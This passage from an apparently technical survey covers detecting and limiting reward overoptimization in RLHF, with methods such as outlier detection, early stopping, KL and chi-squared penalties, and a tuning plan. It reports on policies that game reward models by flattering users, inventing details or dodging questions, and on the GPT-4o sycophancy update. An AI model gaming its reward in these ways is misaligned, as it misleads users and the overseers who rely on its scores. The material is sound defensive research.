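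Another approach looks for responses that the reward model represents in an unusual way. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, train a reward model to compress each response into a short vector that keeps the information needed to predict preferences and discards the rest. They collect the vectors of the reference policy's responses and calculate their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. For a new response with vector z, the squared Mahalanobis distance is

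D² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

D² measures how far the response lies from the average, adjusted for how much the reference responses vary in each direction. If the reference vectors are normally distributed, D² follows a chi-squared distribution, so the developer can calculate how often a reference response would lie that far out. With a vector of only two numbers, 1% of reference responses would have a D² above 9.2, about three standard deviations from the center. The method can flag responses beyond such a threshold as hacked, and the share of the policy's responses that it flags is the warning signal. Under the reference policy, that share should be about 1%.

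Across four language models and 15 datasets, Miao and colleagues found that hacked responses consistently stood out as outliers, while normal ones stayed close to the reference responses. GPT-4 labeled the responses as hacked or normal, so the result shows agreement with GPT-4's labels rather than human ones. They propose using the share of responses flagged as outliers to guide the tuning of settings and early stopping.

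The signal needs no gold labels during training, but it detects unfamiliar responses, which aren't always bad. A policy that learns a better style may also produce outliers. More seriously, a policy can get worse without writing anything unusual. Suppose the reference policy agrees with a user's false belief half the time, and training raises that to 90%. The reference policy often wrote such responses, so the share of outliers needn't rise.

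Energy loss is a related signal, measured inside the policy. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the sum of the absolute values of the numbers entering the model's final layer, minus the same sum for the numbers leaving it. Energy loss rose gradually during reinforcement learning and was especially high in responses that GPT-4 identified as hacked.

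They used the signal as a penalty instead of a stopping rule, subtracting from the reward a multiple of the change in energy loss relative to the reference policy. On helpfulness prompts with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, GPT-4 preferred this method's responses to those from PPO with a KL penalty in 59% of comparisons, and preferred the KL version in 11%. A stopping rule would also need a threshold, which is hard to choose because energy loss rises during normal training too.

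### Stopping when evaluation scores fall

The most direct rule is to evaluate the policy at intervals and stop when its scores decline. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for cloud platforms where many customers share processors. Its scheduler ends a preference-training job after its evaluation score falls twice in a row, keeps the best checkpoint and gives the processors to other jobs.

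All of their results come from simulated jobs, not from training real models. They programmed 60% of the simulated RLHF runs to overoptimize, with quality peaking 55% to 75% of the way through and then falling. In the other 40%, quality rose to the end. They added random noise to the evaluation scores and hid from the scheduler which runs would decline.

| Stopping rule | Declining runs stopped | Share of stops that were correct | Planned compute saved |
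|---|---|---|---|
| Two consecutive evaluation declines | 99.3% | 98.3% | 9.9% |
| Fixed point, 65% of the way through | 100% | 57.1% | 31.7% |
| Training loss levels off | 38.3% | 57.0% | 3.2% |

The fixed rule stops every RLHF run, so it cuts short all the healthy ones. Zhang and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 1.5% for their own rule, but the denominator appears to include other types of jobs, whose quality never declines. Among healthy RLHF runs alone, the rate works out to about 2.3%.

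The saving in compute was modest because the simulated evaluations were infrequent. They came after every 15% of the run, so a job that peaked at 65% could not show a second decline before the 90% mark. Evaluating every 5% raised the saving to 24%.

Noisy evaluations weaken the rule. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.05, 91% of stops were correct and the rule caught 89% of declining runs. At 0.12 these figures fell to 81% and 70%.

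The rule could raise more false alarms on real runs than in the simulation, which included no runs that leveled off. If true quality is constant and the noise is independent, three successive scores will be in falling order one time in six. Over ten evaluations, the rule would stop 77% of such runs by chance. Stopping a run that has leveled off does little harm, though the developer may wrongly conclude that it was overoptimized. If quality is still rising slowly, a false alarm means missing some of the remaining improvement. A safer rule would compare each score with the best so far and stop only when the drop is larger than noise would explain. Detecting a smaller drop takes more labels.

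Zhang and colleagues say the main test still missing is replaying the rule on records of real training runs. Their percentages show that the rule works when training curves look the way they assumed, but not how accurate it would be on an actual platform.

A stopping rule can't detect harm that the evaluation doesn't measure. OpenAI's tests of its April 2025 update to GPT-4o didn't cover flattery, so a rule based on those tests would have let training continue. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, average gold reward ended higher than it started even in policies that had learned to invent details or avoid questions. DeepSeek noticed its problem because it was tracking a coding score that was independent of the helpfulness model. Developers can reduce this risk by tracking a few specific faults alongside average quality, especially those the reward model seems to favor, and by treating a sharp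 rise in any of them as a reason to stop.

### Refreshing the reward model instead of stopping

Developers can also keep training for longer by updating the reward model as the policy changes. Bai and colleagues did this with new human comparisons, updating their reward models and policies about once a week. Ackermann and colleagues instead retrain on the old comparisons, giving more weight to those that resemble the current policy's output. In theory, the weight should be

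w = [ π(y_w|x) · π(y_l|x) ] / [ π_ref(y_w|x) · π_ref(y_l|x) ]

With limited data, a few comparisons would get enormous weights and dominate the training. Ackermann and colleagues therefore raised the weights to the power 0.001, which makes them almost equal. A pair of responses that has become 500 million times less probable than under the reference policy still keeps 98% of its weight. They also made a second adjustment, which made little difference.

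The weighting may therefore explain only a small part of the improvement. The researchers tested parts of the method separately on Reddit summaries, with a one-billion-parameter policy and one random seed.

| Method | Win rate against reference summaries |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO, resetting the optimizer and value function | 60.0% |
| PPO, measuring KL from a more recent policy | 67.5% |
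| Full method, one retraining | 68.6% |
| Full method, two retrainings | 71.7% |

Replacing the reference policy alone accounts for 7.9 of the 12.1 points gained. This may mean the original penalty was too strict, since replacing the reference weakens it. The remaining 4.2 points are not much larger than the variation between seeds, which had a standard deviation of 2.7 points for ordinary PPO in the main experiment. The tests also didn't include a reward model retrained with exactly equal weights, so it's unclear whether the weighting helped or whether a newly trained model was useful because it made somewhat different mistakes.

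Ackermann and colleagues varied β in ordinary PPO to check whether a weaker penalty would work as well as their full method. A coefficient of 0.03 gave a higher gold score than their default of 0.05, but no value matched the full method's best gold score or its gold score at a given KL divergence. The comparison gave PPO an advantage, since they didn't tune β for their own method. However, they used only one seed and measured the gold score with a reward model. In a separate test where GPT-4.1 nano provided both the training labels and the final judgments, the win rate rose from 57.0% with ordinary PPO to 70.4% with the full method.

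DeepSeek said it avoided learned rewards for reasoning partly because retraining the reward model takes extra computation and adds complexity. For Ackermann and colleagues' small model, two retrainings increased the total time modestly, from 549 to 653 minutes. Retraining more often than every 100,000 responses gave worse results, possibly because PPO's value function, which predicts the expected reward, has to be relearned each time.

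Retraining the reward model lets developers optimize for longer, but they still have to decide when to stop. In a longer run, the win rate rose to 74.4% after the third retraining and only to 74.9% after the fourth. Retraining on old comparisons also adds no judgments about kinds of responses that labelers never saw. Once the policy produces such responses, developers have to collect new comparisons or stop.

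## Deriving a limit from preference data and reward uncertainty

Sweeps and early stopping find the right strength of optimization by trial, which takes training runs and gold labels. Several theoretical papers instead derive a limit from what a developer might know in advance, such as the number of preference comparisons or the likely size of the reward model's errors. Each derivation needs at least one quantity that developers can't yet measure well, so none replaces a sweep.

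### How much improvement a dataset can support

A reward model trained on few comparisons can't reliably tell the very best responses apart, so at some point further optimization has nothing left to find. Aouad and colleagues worked out where that point lies in a simplified model. Every possible response has a true reward, drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response suits a given prompt with probability p. The developer has M comparisons between pairs of responses. A policy with a KL divergence of at most K then improves the average true reward by at most

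gain ≤ σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

The limit from K comes from a general inequality between averages and KL divergence. The reference policy picks responses without regard to reward, so their rewards are normally distributed. For any positive number t, the inequality gives t · gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2. Dividing by t and setting t to √(2K)/σ gives an upper limit of σ√(2K) on the gain. The ideal policy reaches this limit when rewards are normally distributed and the reward model makes no errors.

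The limit from the data comes from counting the compared responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and on average at most 2pM of them suit the prompt. The developer knows nothing about uncompared responses, so picking one yields only average quality. The policy can do no better than the best of the compared responses, and the expected maximum of N normal draws is at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean. The 1 in the formula accounts for the option of picking an uncompared response.

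Once the KL budget K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), increasing it further cannot raise the bound. Aouad and colleagues therefore advise letting K grow like log(pM). They also proved that, when K and p√(2M) are large, ranking a set of √(2M) responses by comparing every pair can achieve a gain of roughly σ√(2 · min{K, log(p√(2M))}). The table uses p = 1, the most favorable case.

| Comparisons (M) | log M | Budget at which the achievable gain levels off (nats) | Budget at which the upper bound levels off (nats) |
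|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 6.4 | 3.5 | 7.1 |
| 30,000 | 10.3 | 5.5 | 11.0 |
| 300,000 | 12.6 | 6.7 | 13.3 |

Increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 nearly doubles log M, but under this law the improvement grows with the square root of log M, so 500 times as much data yields only about 40% more improvement. The two bounds on the gain differ by a factor of about √2, and the corresponding budgets differ by a factor of two. Even with p known to be 1, the theory gives a useful budget of anywhere from 6.7 to 13.3 nats for 300,000 comparisons.

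Developers have no way to measure p. If p were 0.001, the upper limit for 300,000 comparisons would fall from 13.3 to 6.4 nats. Taken literally, p is close to zero for most open-ended prompts, since an answer to one question seldom answers another. Aouad and colleagues call p a stylized measure of how well preference data generalizes across prompts. Real reward models generalize by learning features that good responses share, but in the theory, each response's quality is independent of the others.

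The unknown p matters less when a developer compares two datasets, because log(pM) equals log p + log M. Ten times as much data should raise the budget by 1.2 to 2.3 nats whatever p is. For best-of-n, that means multiplying n by about 3 to 10. A developer who has already measured the best n for one reward model could use this to make a first guess at the new best n after collecting more comparisons of the same kind.

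The theory doesn't explain why quality falls after the peak. The proof of the achievable gain uses an ideal proxy, the expected true reward given the comparisons, and optimizing that proxy harder never lowers expected true reward. Exceeding the budget is therefore only useless in the theory, but it does harm in practice because real reward models have errors that the ideal proxy lacks.

### What the experiments tested

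Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold measure and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on its preferences. They drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the peak gold reward that best-of-n reached with each proxy. For the smallest proxy, trained on noiseless labels, a line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward across ten dataset sizes, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M.

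Those results rule out fast growth, but they barely distinguish √(log M) from log M, which explained 99.0%. With noisy labels, log M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better. When the two curves are scaled to meet at both ends of this range, they differ by at most about 4% of the total rise. Every fit also had a free slope and intercept, so the fits did not test the theory's predicted size of the gain.

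More importantly for anyone choosing a budget, the fits describe only the height of the peak. Aouad and colleagues fitted no law to the n at which each proxy peaked. Their largest n was 8,192, or 8.0 nats, so the experiment could not have found a peak at 13.3 nats, which the upper bound allows for the largest dataset. Reaching 13.3 nats would have taken about 1.6 million responses per prompt.

They got similar results by reweighting the same responses with exp(r/β), which imitates an ideal reinforcement-learning policy. They trained no policies and used no human labels. PPO typically uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same effect, so a limit of log(pM) nats could be much too strict for it. They enlarged the dataset by going from two prompts to 1,000, with 300 comparisons for each, so some of the improvement may have come from more varied prompts rather than more comparisons.

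### Subtracting a charge for uncertainty

A developer can also change the reward so that the policy gains less from responses whose quality is uncertain. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives such a penalty from the KL coefficient β. The paper replaces each response's score with a distribution of possible rewards that has mean μ and standard deviation σ. σ measures uncertainty about a single response's reward, not the spread of rewards across responses.

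They then imagine an adversary who may substitute a worse distribution but pays β for every nat by which it differs from the original. The response's effective reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

effective reward = −β · log E[exp(−r/β)]

If the distribution is normal, the adversary's best move lowers the mean by σ²/β and costs σ²/(2β), which leaves

effective reward = μ − σ²/(2β)

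Suppose β is 0.5 and two responses have mean scores of 2.0 and 1.6, with standard deviations of 0.8 and 0.3. After the uncertainty penalty, their effective rewards are 2.0 − 0.64 = 1.36 and 1.6 − 0.09 = 1.51, so the second response now ranks higher. Under the ideal policy, the penalty reduces the factor multiplying the first response's probability from 2.2 times the second's to 0.74 times. The order flips for any β below about 0.69.

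The formula has one fewer setting because Hahami and colleagues use β for both the KL penalty and the uncertainty penalty. They do this only for simplicity, and say that the two coefficients play distinct roles and need not match. A developer who sets them separately has to choose their ratio.

The normal formula also gives extreme values at the coefficients developers use. If five reward models score a response 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3, the mean is 2 and the variance is 0.625. At β = 0.05 the effective reward is −4.25, far below the lowest score. The exact formula, applied to the five scores, gives 1.08. Its result approaches the lowest score as β approaches zero and the mean as β grows.

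### How well ensembles measure uncertainty

The usual way to estimate σ is to train several reward models and measure how much they disagree. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* tested three ways to combine the scores of five models: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Either of the last two removed the decline in quality under best-of-n up to n = 12,500. Under PPO they reduced the decline, and adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably lowering final quality. With a single reward model, eliminating the decline required a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered final quality substantially.

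The tied formula would give the variance a weight of 50 for a KL coefficient of 0.01. The weight was 0.1 in a PPO run whose variance the researchers tracked. Hahami and colleagues suggest that a freely chosen weight may compensate for badly calibrated variances. If so, the tied formula is usable only once the variances are accurate.

The disagreement did contain useful information. With noisy labels, the variance among the five models grew about 2.5-fold when PPO optimized only their mean, but only about 20% when the reward included the variance penalty. Without the penalty, PPO was evidently moving toward responses on which the models disagreed.

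The variance of five scores is a very rough estimate of σ², though. Hahami and colleagues put its relative error at √(2/(5 − 1)), or 71%, for normally distributed scores. In the example with two responses, an error of that size could put the first response's effective reward as low as 0.91 or as high as 1.81. The second's is 1.51, so the error could change which response has the higher effective reward. Reducing the relative error to 10% would take about 200 reward models.

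Adding models doesn't reveal errors that they all share, such as a bias learned from the labelers. The five models had the same pretrained base and the same comparisons, and differed only in the random starting values of their final layer and the order of the data. Hahami and colleagues note that Eisenstein and colleagues had earlier found such shared failures. The σ in the formula is the full uncertainty about human judgment, including where all the models agree, so developers can't yet measure it.

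### A stopping rule with a guarantee

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a stopping point for optimization from a limit on how much the proxy can differ from the true reward. It represents a policy as a vector of how often the policy takes each action in each situation, and a reward as a vector of what each of those actions earns. A policy's average reward is the dot product of the two vectors. The angle θ between the proxy and true rewards, once differences that cannot affect how policies rank are removed, measures how much the two rewards disagree. At 0° they rank all policies identically.

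Suppose an update moves the policy in a direction at an angle φ to the proxy reward. The proxy then improves at cos φ times its fastest possible rate. The true reward could lie up to θ further away, so it is sure to improve only if φ + θ is less than 90°, which is the same as cos φ > sin θ. The rule is to stop before the first update for which

(increase in proxy reward) / (distance moved) < sin θ · (length of the proxy reward vector)

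Training stops once the proxy's rate of improvement falls below a set fraction of its fastest rate, which is half with θ at 30° and 17% with θ at 10°. The paper's pseudocode reverses the inequality, but the formal statement is correct. If the proxy's rate of improvement falls steadily, this rule picks the checkpoint with the best worst-case result in the run.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small artificial environments, such as grids and random networks, with at most a few hundred states. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments, and the rule prevented every fall. But it also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The rule must guard against every true reward within the angle θ, so it also stops many runs early in which true reward would never have fallen.

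Developers can't measure θ for a language model. The angle gives equal weight to every possible response, including gibberish that no policy would write, so they can't find it by judging a sample of ordinary responses. If they underestimate θ, the guarantee no longer holds, and the policy may get as much worse as it would without the rule. An overestimate keeps the guarantee but stops training sooner.

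### Chi-squared divergence in place of KL

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, replace the angle with something closer to what developers can estimate: the correlation r between the proxy and the true reward over the reference policy's own responses. Their guarantee uses the chi-squared divergence χ², which is the policy's average of π/π_ref − 1. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio. A response that has become 1,000 times as probable counts as 6.9 in the KL average and 999 in the chi-squared average. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that

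(true gain) / σ_true ≥ (1/r) · [ (proxy gain) / σ_proxy − √( (1 − r²) · χ² ) ]

where each σ is that reward's standard deviation under the reference policy. To maximize the right-hand side, a developer subtracts λ√χ² from the proxy reward, with λ = σ_proxy · √(1 − r²). At r = 0.8, λ is 0.6 standard deviations. Since √(1 − r²) is the sine of the angle whose cosine is r, this closely resembles Karwowski and colleagues' rule, except that responses now count in proportion to how often the reference policy writes them.

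The guarantee is conservative. If proxy rewards are normally distributed and the policy is optimal for a KL penalty, a gain of g standard deviations corresponds to a KL divergence of g²/2 and a chi-squared divergence of exp(g²) − 1. At r = 0.8, the right-hand side of the bound turns negative at a gain of about 1.3 standard deviations, or 0.9 nats. At r = 0.95, it turns negative at about 1.8 nats. At 10 nats, √χ² is about 22,000, and the bound is too loose to be useful. OpenAI's policies often kept improving up to about that point, so the bound's worst case is much worse than what usually happens.

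In a language-model test with a larger reward model as the gold measure, the best chi-squared penalty reached a median score of 16.94, compared with 16.81 for the best KL penalty, 16.37 for the reference policy and 9.16 with no penalty. The KL scores had a standard deviation of 0.27 across five seeds, so the difference between the two penalties could easily be chance. The chi-squared penalty worked over a wider range of coefficients, which would make it easier to tune. Laidlaw and colleagues still searched for its coefficient, between σ_proxy/10,000 and σ_proxy, instead of calculating it from r.

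Their stronger evidence concerns agents that act over many steps. A policy can stay close to the reference in each action and still end up in very different situations. In a simulation of diabetes care, giving slightly less insulin each time led to dangerous glucose levels. Penalizing changes in the actions did not improve on the reference policy. Penalizing changes in the combination of situations and actions cut the loss from 72,600 to 47,600. The two penalties are equivalent for a single response to a prompt.

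The correlation r is the easiest of these inputs to approximate, since people can rate a sample of the reference policy's responses. But raters disagree, and this noise lowers the measured correlation below the correlation with true quality. Correcting for it requires repeated ratings of the same responses and an assumption that the raters don't share a bias.

### When errors have heavy tails

A KL budget limits damage only if a policy cannot raise the proxy reward much without moving far from the reference model. Kwa and colleagues proved that this condition fails when the reward model's scores are heavy-tailed. A policy can then reach any average proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence and no gain in true quality.

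A policy can raise its average score substantially with little KL divergence from the reference policy by occasionally writing responses with enormous scores. Suppose that under the reference policy the chance of a score above s is 1/s³. Scores above one million then have a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ and average 1.5 million. If a policy writes such responses once in 10,000 times and otherwise matches the reference policy, its average score rises by 150 points. Its KL divergence is about 0.0001 · log(10⁻⁴/10⁻¹⁸), or 0.003 nats. If scores were normally distributed, 0.003 nats could raise the average by less than a tenth of a standard deviation.

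A controller that holds KL divergence at a target would not detect a problem with this policy. A chi-squared penalty would be large, because the same change makes √χ² about 100,000. When scores have a finite variance, the gain in average proxy reward can't exceed √χ² standard deviations, so a chi-squared limit bounds the gain even where a KL limit fails to. Bounding the reward above and below also prevents the problem, but it hides real differences beyond the bounds.

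Kwa and colleagues looked for such responses by searching for token sequences that scored highly with an open reward model, Starling 7B. The best one they found scored only about 1.9 points above the average response from Llama 2, the policy in the test, and Llama 2 was extremely unlikely to produce it. Using it 1% of the time would require 13.35 nats and raise the average score by about 0.02 points. Heavy tails therefore don't seem to be what limits current reward models. But the search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences, and neither searches nor ordinary samples can rule out a rare, extreme error that reinforcement learning might find.

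Light tails are not enough either if the size of the errors depends on quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy is exact for very good and very bad responses, but it adds noise with a variance of 4 to the scores of those within 1 of the average. The noise averages zero at every level of quality, but the highest scores still go almost entirely to mediocre responses whose scores the noise has raised. True quality therefore never gets beyond 1, however hard the developer optimizes. The paper gives the limit as 0, but among the mediocre responses, the better ones are still more likely to get the highest scores. An accurate penalty for uncertainty would fix this case because it would lower only the noisy scores, whereas a KL limit would not fix it.

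### Whether a limit addresses the right problem

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, object more broadly that training with a KL limit still picks the policy with the highest flawed score among the policies the limit allows. They call the limit a last-resort hedge and argue for correcting the reward first.

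In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, no choice of β raised average true quality above about 0.63 because the reward model wrongly scored C highest. If the developer had corrected C's score, stronger optimization would have brought average true quality close to 1.

Wang, Liu and Blanchet therefore optimize against a range of plausible rewards. For each prompt, they consider every set of rewards whose total difference from the proxy's scores is at most δ. A standard robust method picks the policy with the highest worst-case reward. Their method minimizes worst-case regret, the shortfall from the policy that would have been best under the same rewards. If three responses score 2, 1 and 0 and δ is 2, the standard method gives the top two responses 50% probability each. The regret method gives them 75% and 25%, so it hedges while preserving the proxy's ranking. At δ = 6, it gives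 the three responses 50%, 33% and 17%.

They trained a policy with half a billion parameters and measured peak improvement with a separate reward model. The standard robust method peaked at 0.79, PPO at 1.20, GRPO at 1.27 and the regret method at 1.43. An ensemble with a variance penalty reached 1.00, below plain PPO, which seems to contradict the earlier ensemble results. The difference may be partly because the earlier study mostly compared quality at the end of a fixed run, and a pessimistic reward can prevent a late decline without raising the peak.

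None of these runs had a KL penalty in its objective, so the experiment doesn't test the claim that correcting the reward works better than limiting drift. The method also requires calibration. Wang, Liu and Blanchet set the starting value of δ by comparing the proxy's scores with those of a stronger reward model, then increased it as KL divergence from the initial policy grew. They tuned the rate of increase on prompts scored by the stronger model. A developer would need to know the proxy's total error relative to human judgment on responses the policy has not yet written, which a stronger reward model can only approximate. Quality could still decline when policies drifted too far, even with the corrected reward, so the developer would also have to choose a stopping point.

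## A tuning plan with numbers, from quality measure to report

A small team can tune the strength of optimization with two or three training runs and about 2,000 human labels. The team chooses a gold measure and uses best-of-n to find roughly where the reward model becomes unreliable. It then trains past that point while saving checkpoints, picks one a little short of the peak in quality, and confirms the choice on new prompts. Some of these steps rest on experiments and others on inference, and nobody seems to have published a test of the whole sequence.

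### Choosing the gold measure

| Gold measure | Cost | Main source of bias |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | A few minutes of paid work per comparison | Labelers may like the same superficial features that the reward model learned to like |
| Judge model | One or two model calls per comparison | The judge may share preferences with whatever labeled the reward model's training data |
| Held-out reward model | Almost nothing per response, but it uses up preference data | It learns from the same labelers and prompts as the proxy |

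The gold measure's errors should differ from the proxy's as much as possible. AlpacaEval 2 did not meet this standard for Ivison and colleagues, because GPT-4's preferences shaped both the benchmark and the reward model. Their policy scored highest on it at the weakest penalty. Over three passes through the prompts, its AlpacaEval 2 win rate kept rising, but its scores on grade-school math and on IFEval, a test of instruction following, rose and then fell. A team that used AlpacaEval 2 as its gold measure would have picked the longest run.

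Human judgment can fail in the same way, as it did with the April 2025 update to GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tested candidate models on a small number of users and looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Thumbs ratings were also one of the update's new reward signals, so the user trial partly measured what training had optimized. OpenAI acknowledged in an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

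OpenAI believes that several changes, each of which looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. It doesn't blame the overall strength of optimization. But giving one reward more weight is a way of optimizing it harder, so a team that adds a reward should repeat its tuning with the full combination. OpenAI also overrode its expert testers' doubts because users in the trial liked the model. It now commits to blocking launches over such concerns even when user trials look good. A small team can do the same by writing down, before it sees any scores, which faults would rule out a setting.

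For most teams, it is probably best to draw the quality curve with a judge model and check the judge against human labels. The judge should come from a different model family than the one that labeled the preference data. A held-out reward model takes little compute to run and is useful for detecting over-optimization during training. Lambert notes in *Over Optimization* that in Anthropic's split-data experiment, gains stopped carrying over to the held-out model after about 150,000 training samples.

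The team needs to check the judge on heavily optimized responses, because a judge that agrees with people on ordinary responses may not agree with them on these. The gold judge used by Raychev and colleagues agreed with 79% of Reddit votes on held-out stories written by people, but that is weak evidence of how well it rated the policies' later stories. They suggest, but haven't tested, that fine-tuned judges may rely more on their original models' preferences as text becomes less familiar. If so, a gold judge and a proxy from the same model family would make the same mistakes on unfamiliar text, where the team most needs them to differ.

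### How many labels to collect

Suppose the team compares a trained policy with the reference policy, one comparison per prompt, and wants to know whether the true win rate p differs from 50%. The number of comparisons it needs is about

n = [ (1.96 · 0.5 + 0.84 · √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5) ]²

The 1.96 sets a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power).

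| True win rate | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 51% | 19,600 |
| 53% | 2,180 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 60% | 190 |

Separating two settings takes more labels if the team compares each one with the reference policy than if it compares them directly, because both win rates are noisy. If the win rates are 5 points apart, each setting needs about 2 · 0.25 · (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.05², or 1,570 labels, for a total of 3,140. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if two policies beat the reference 60% and 55% of the time, the first should beat the second about 55% of the time, which 780 direct comparisons can detect. Direct comparisons suit a final choice between two candidates, but a common opponent is more practical for drawing a curve through many checkpoints.

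Using the same prompts for every setting also saves labels. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends analyzing the difference on each question instead of comparing two averages. If A and B are two settings' scores, the standard error of the difference is

√( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 · SE_A · SE_B · correlation )

With a correlation of 0.3 between the two settings' results, the 1,570 comparisons per setting fall to 1,100.

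Several labels on one prompt give a less precise estimate than the same number spread across different prompts. In Miller's example with right-or-wrong questions of evenly spread difficulty, sampling four answers per question halves the variance, while using four times as many questions cuts it to a quarter. Treating related questions as independent can also make results look far too precise. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the correct standard error was about three times the naive one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. A team with that problem would need roughly three to six times as many labels to reach the precision it reports.

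Unreliable labels shrink the measured differences. If a judge picks the truly better response 80% of the time and errs at random, a true win rate of 55% is measured as 53%, and the number of comparisons needed rises from 780 to 2,180. Extra labels can compensate for random errors, but they can't remove a bias, such as a preference for longer answers.

Labels don't reduce the variation between training runs either. In Ackermann and colleagues' experiment, win rates for ordinary PPO had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across seeds, so the difference between two runs with the same settings would have a standard deviation of 3.8 points. Even with perfect labels, a 5-point gap between two values of β, each tested once, could easily be luck.

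### Why the winner needs fresh labels

Picking the highest-scoring setting also selects for lucky labels, just as picking the highest-scoring checkpoint does. If ten settings all have a true win rate of 55% and the team collects 400 labels for each, every measured rate has a standard error of 2.5 points, and the highest of the ten will average about 59%. On new prompts, that setting will average 55%.

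*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) demonstrated the effect on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare anonymous models. The researchers entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. A developer who published only the higher score would have gained 17 points without improving the model. Small gaps in published rankings deserve similar caution. *evalci* (2026) reanalyzed a public comparison of many models and found that a third of the gaps between neighboring ranks were not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

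The usual remedy is to select on one set of results and report another. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) consider this a reasonable place to start, but warn that it can create false confidence because the second stage gives a fair and precise estimate for the chosen setting without showing whether a different setting was better. They instead resample the original runs many times and repeat the selection each time. A team with few runs could resample its prompts. If the winning checkpoint changes in half of the resamples, the labels can't distinguish the leading candidates, and the team can choose among them on other grounds, such as lower KL divergence.

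### Probing the reward model before training

The team uses one pool of responses per prompt to plot the gold score of best-of-n against the average proxy score of the selected responses, and notes the proxy score at which the gold score peaks. If the gold score never rises, the reward model needs more work, and tuning β would waste compute.

The team can use this proxy score as a rough guide for reinforcement learning, because Gao and colleagues found similar curves for the two methods when plotted against proxy reward. Reinforcement learning reached a higher gold score, and its peak will probably come at a higher proxy score too, so the best-of-n peak works better as the point to start checking closely than as a limit. This advice is an inference from one experimental setup.

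The probe is less reliable for choosing between reward models. Ivison and colleagues tested four with best-of-16 and then with PPO. The one that did worst under best-of-16, with an average gain of 5.8 points over the starting model, produced the second-best PPO policy overall. Another had the lowest AlpacaEval 2 score under best-of-16 (19.0%) and the highest after PPO (31.6%).

### Training, saving and choosing

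One long run with a weak penalty and a constant learning rate can trace most of the quality curve if the penalty acts like early stopping, as it did for Gao and colleagues. A second run with a stronger penalty is a worthwhile check on that assumption. To limit storage, a team can save sample responses more often than model weights and decide later which responses to label. Raychev and colleagues saved responses every 10 steps and weights every 50.

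The team should then choose a checkpoint before the measured peak. Under Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning, a policy keeps 95% of the peak gain at half the peak's KL divergence and 92% at twice the peak's, so stopping early loses slightly less than overshooting by the same factor. The stronger reason to stop early is that any errors the gold measure shares with the proxy make the measured peak come later than the true one.

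A workable rule is to find the checkpoints whose win rates are within one standard error of the highest and take the one with the lowest KL divergence. Nobody appears to have tested this rule on learned rewards. A KL budget calculated from the number of comparisons is too uncertain to justify a choice that conflicts with a measured curve.

### Trying other values of β without retraining

Retraining for each new value of β takes a lot of compute. One PPO run with a 13-billion-parameter policy and reward model took Ivison and colleagues three days on 256 of Google's TPU chips. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that uses an existing model to estimate the result of training with a different β.

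The method starts from the ideal policy, which multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β). Dividing β by a number λ raises that factor to the power λ. The trained policy already contains the factor as its ratio to the reference policy, so

ideal policy at β/λ ∝ π_ref · (π_β / π_ref)^λ

Computing this over whole responses would require a sum over every possible response. Liu and colleagues apply it to one token at a time, which amounts to mixing the two models' logits, the raw scores that a model turns into next-token probabilities:

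mixed logits = λ · (trained model's logits) + (1 − λ) · (reference model's logits)

For a model trained at β = 0.1, setting λ to 0.5 approximates training at β = 0.2, and setting it to 2 approximates training at β = 0.05.

The token-by-token version is only approximate because it ignores what each token might lead to. Suppose a response begins with A or B, equally often under the reference policy. Responses that begin with A always score 1, while those that begin with B score 3 one time in ten and 0 otherwise. At β = 1, the ideal policy begins with A 48% of the time. At β = 0.5, that should fall to 15% because the rare responses that score 3 now get most of the probability, but mixing with λ = 2 gives 47%. The error is smaller at β = 2, where the correct figure is 55% and mixing with λ = 0.5 gives 49%.

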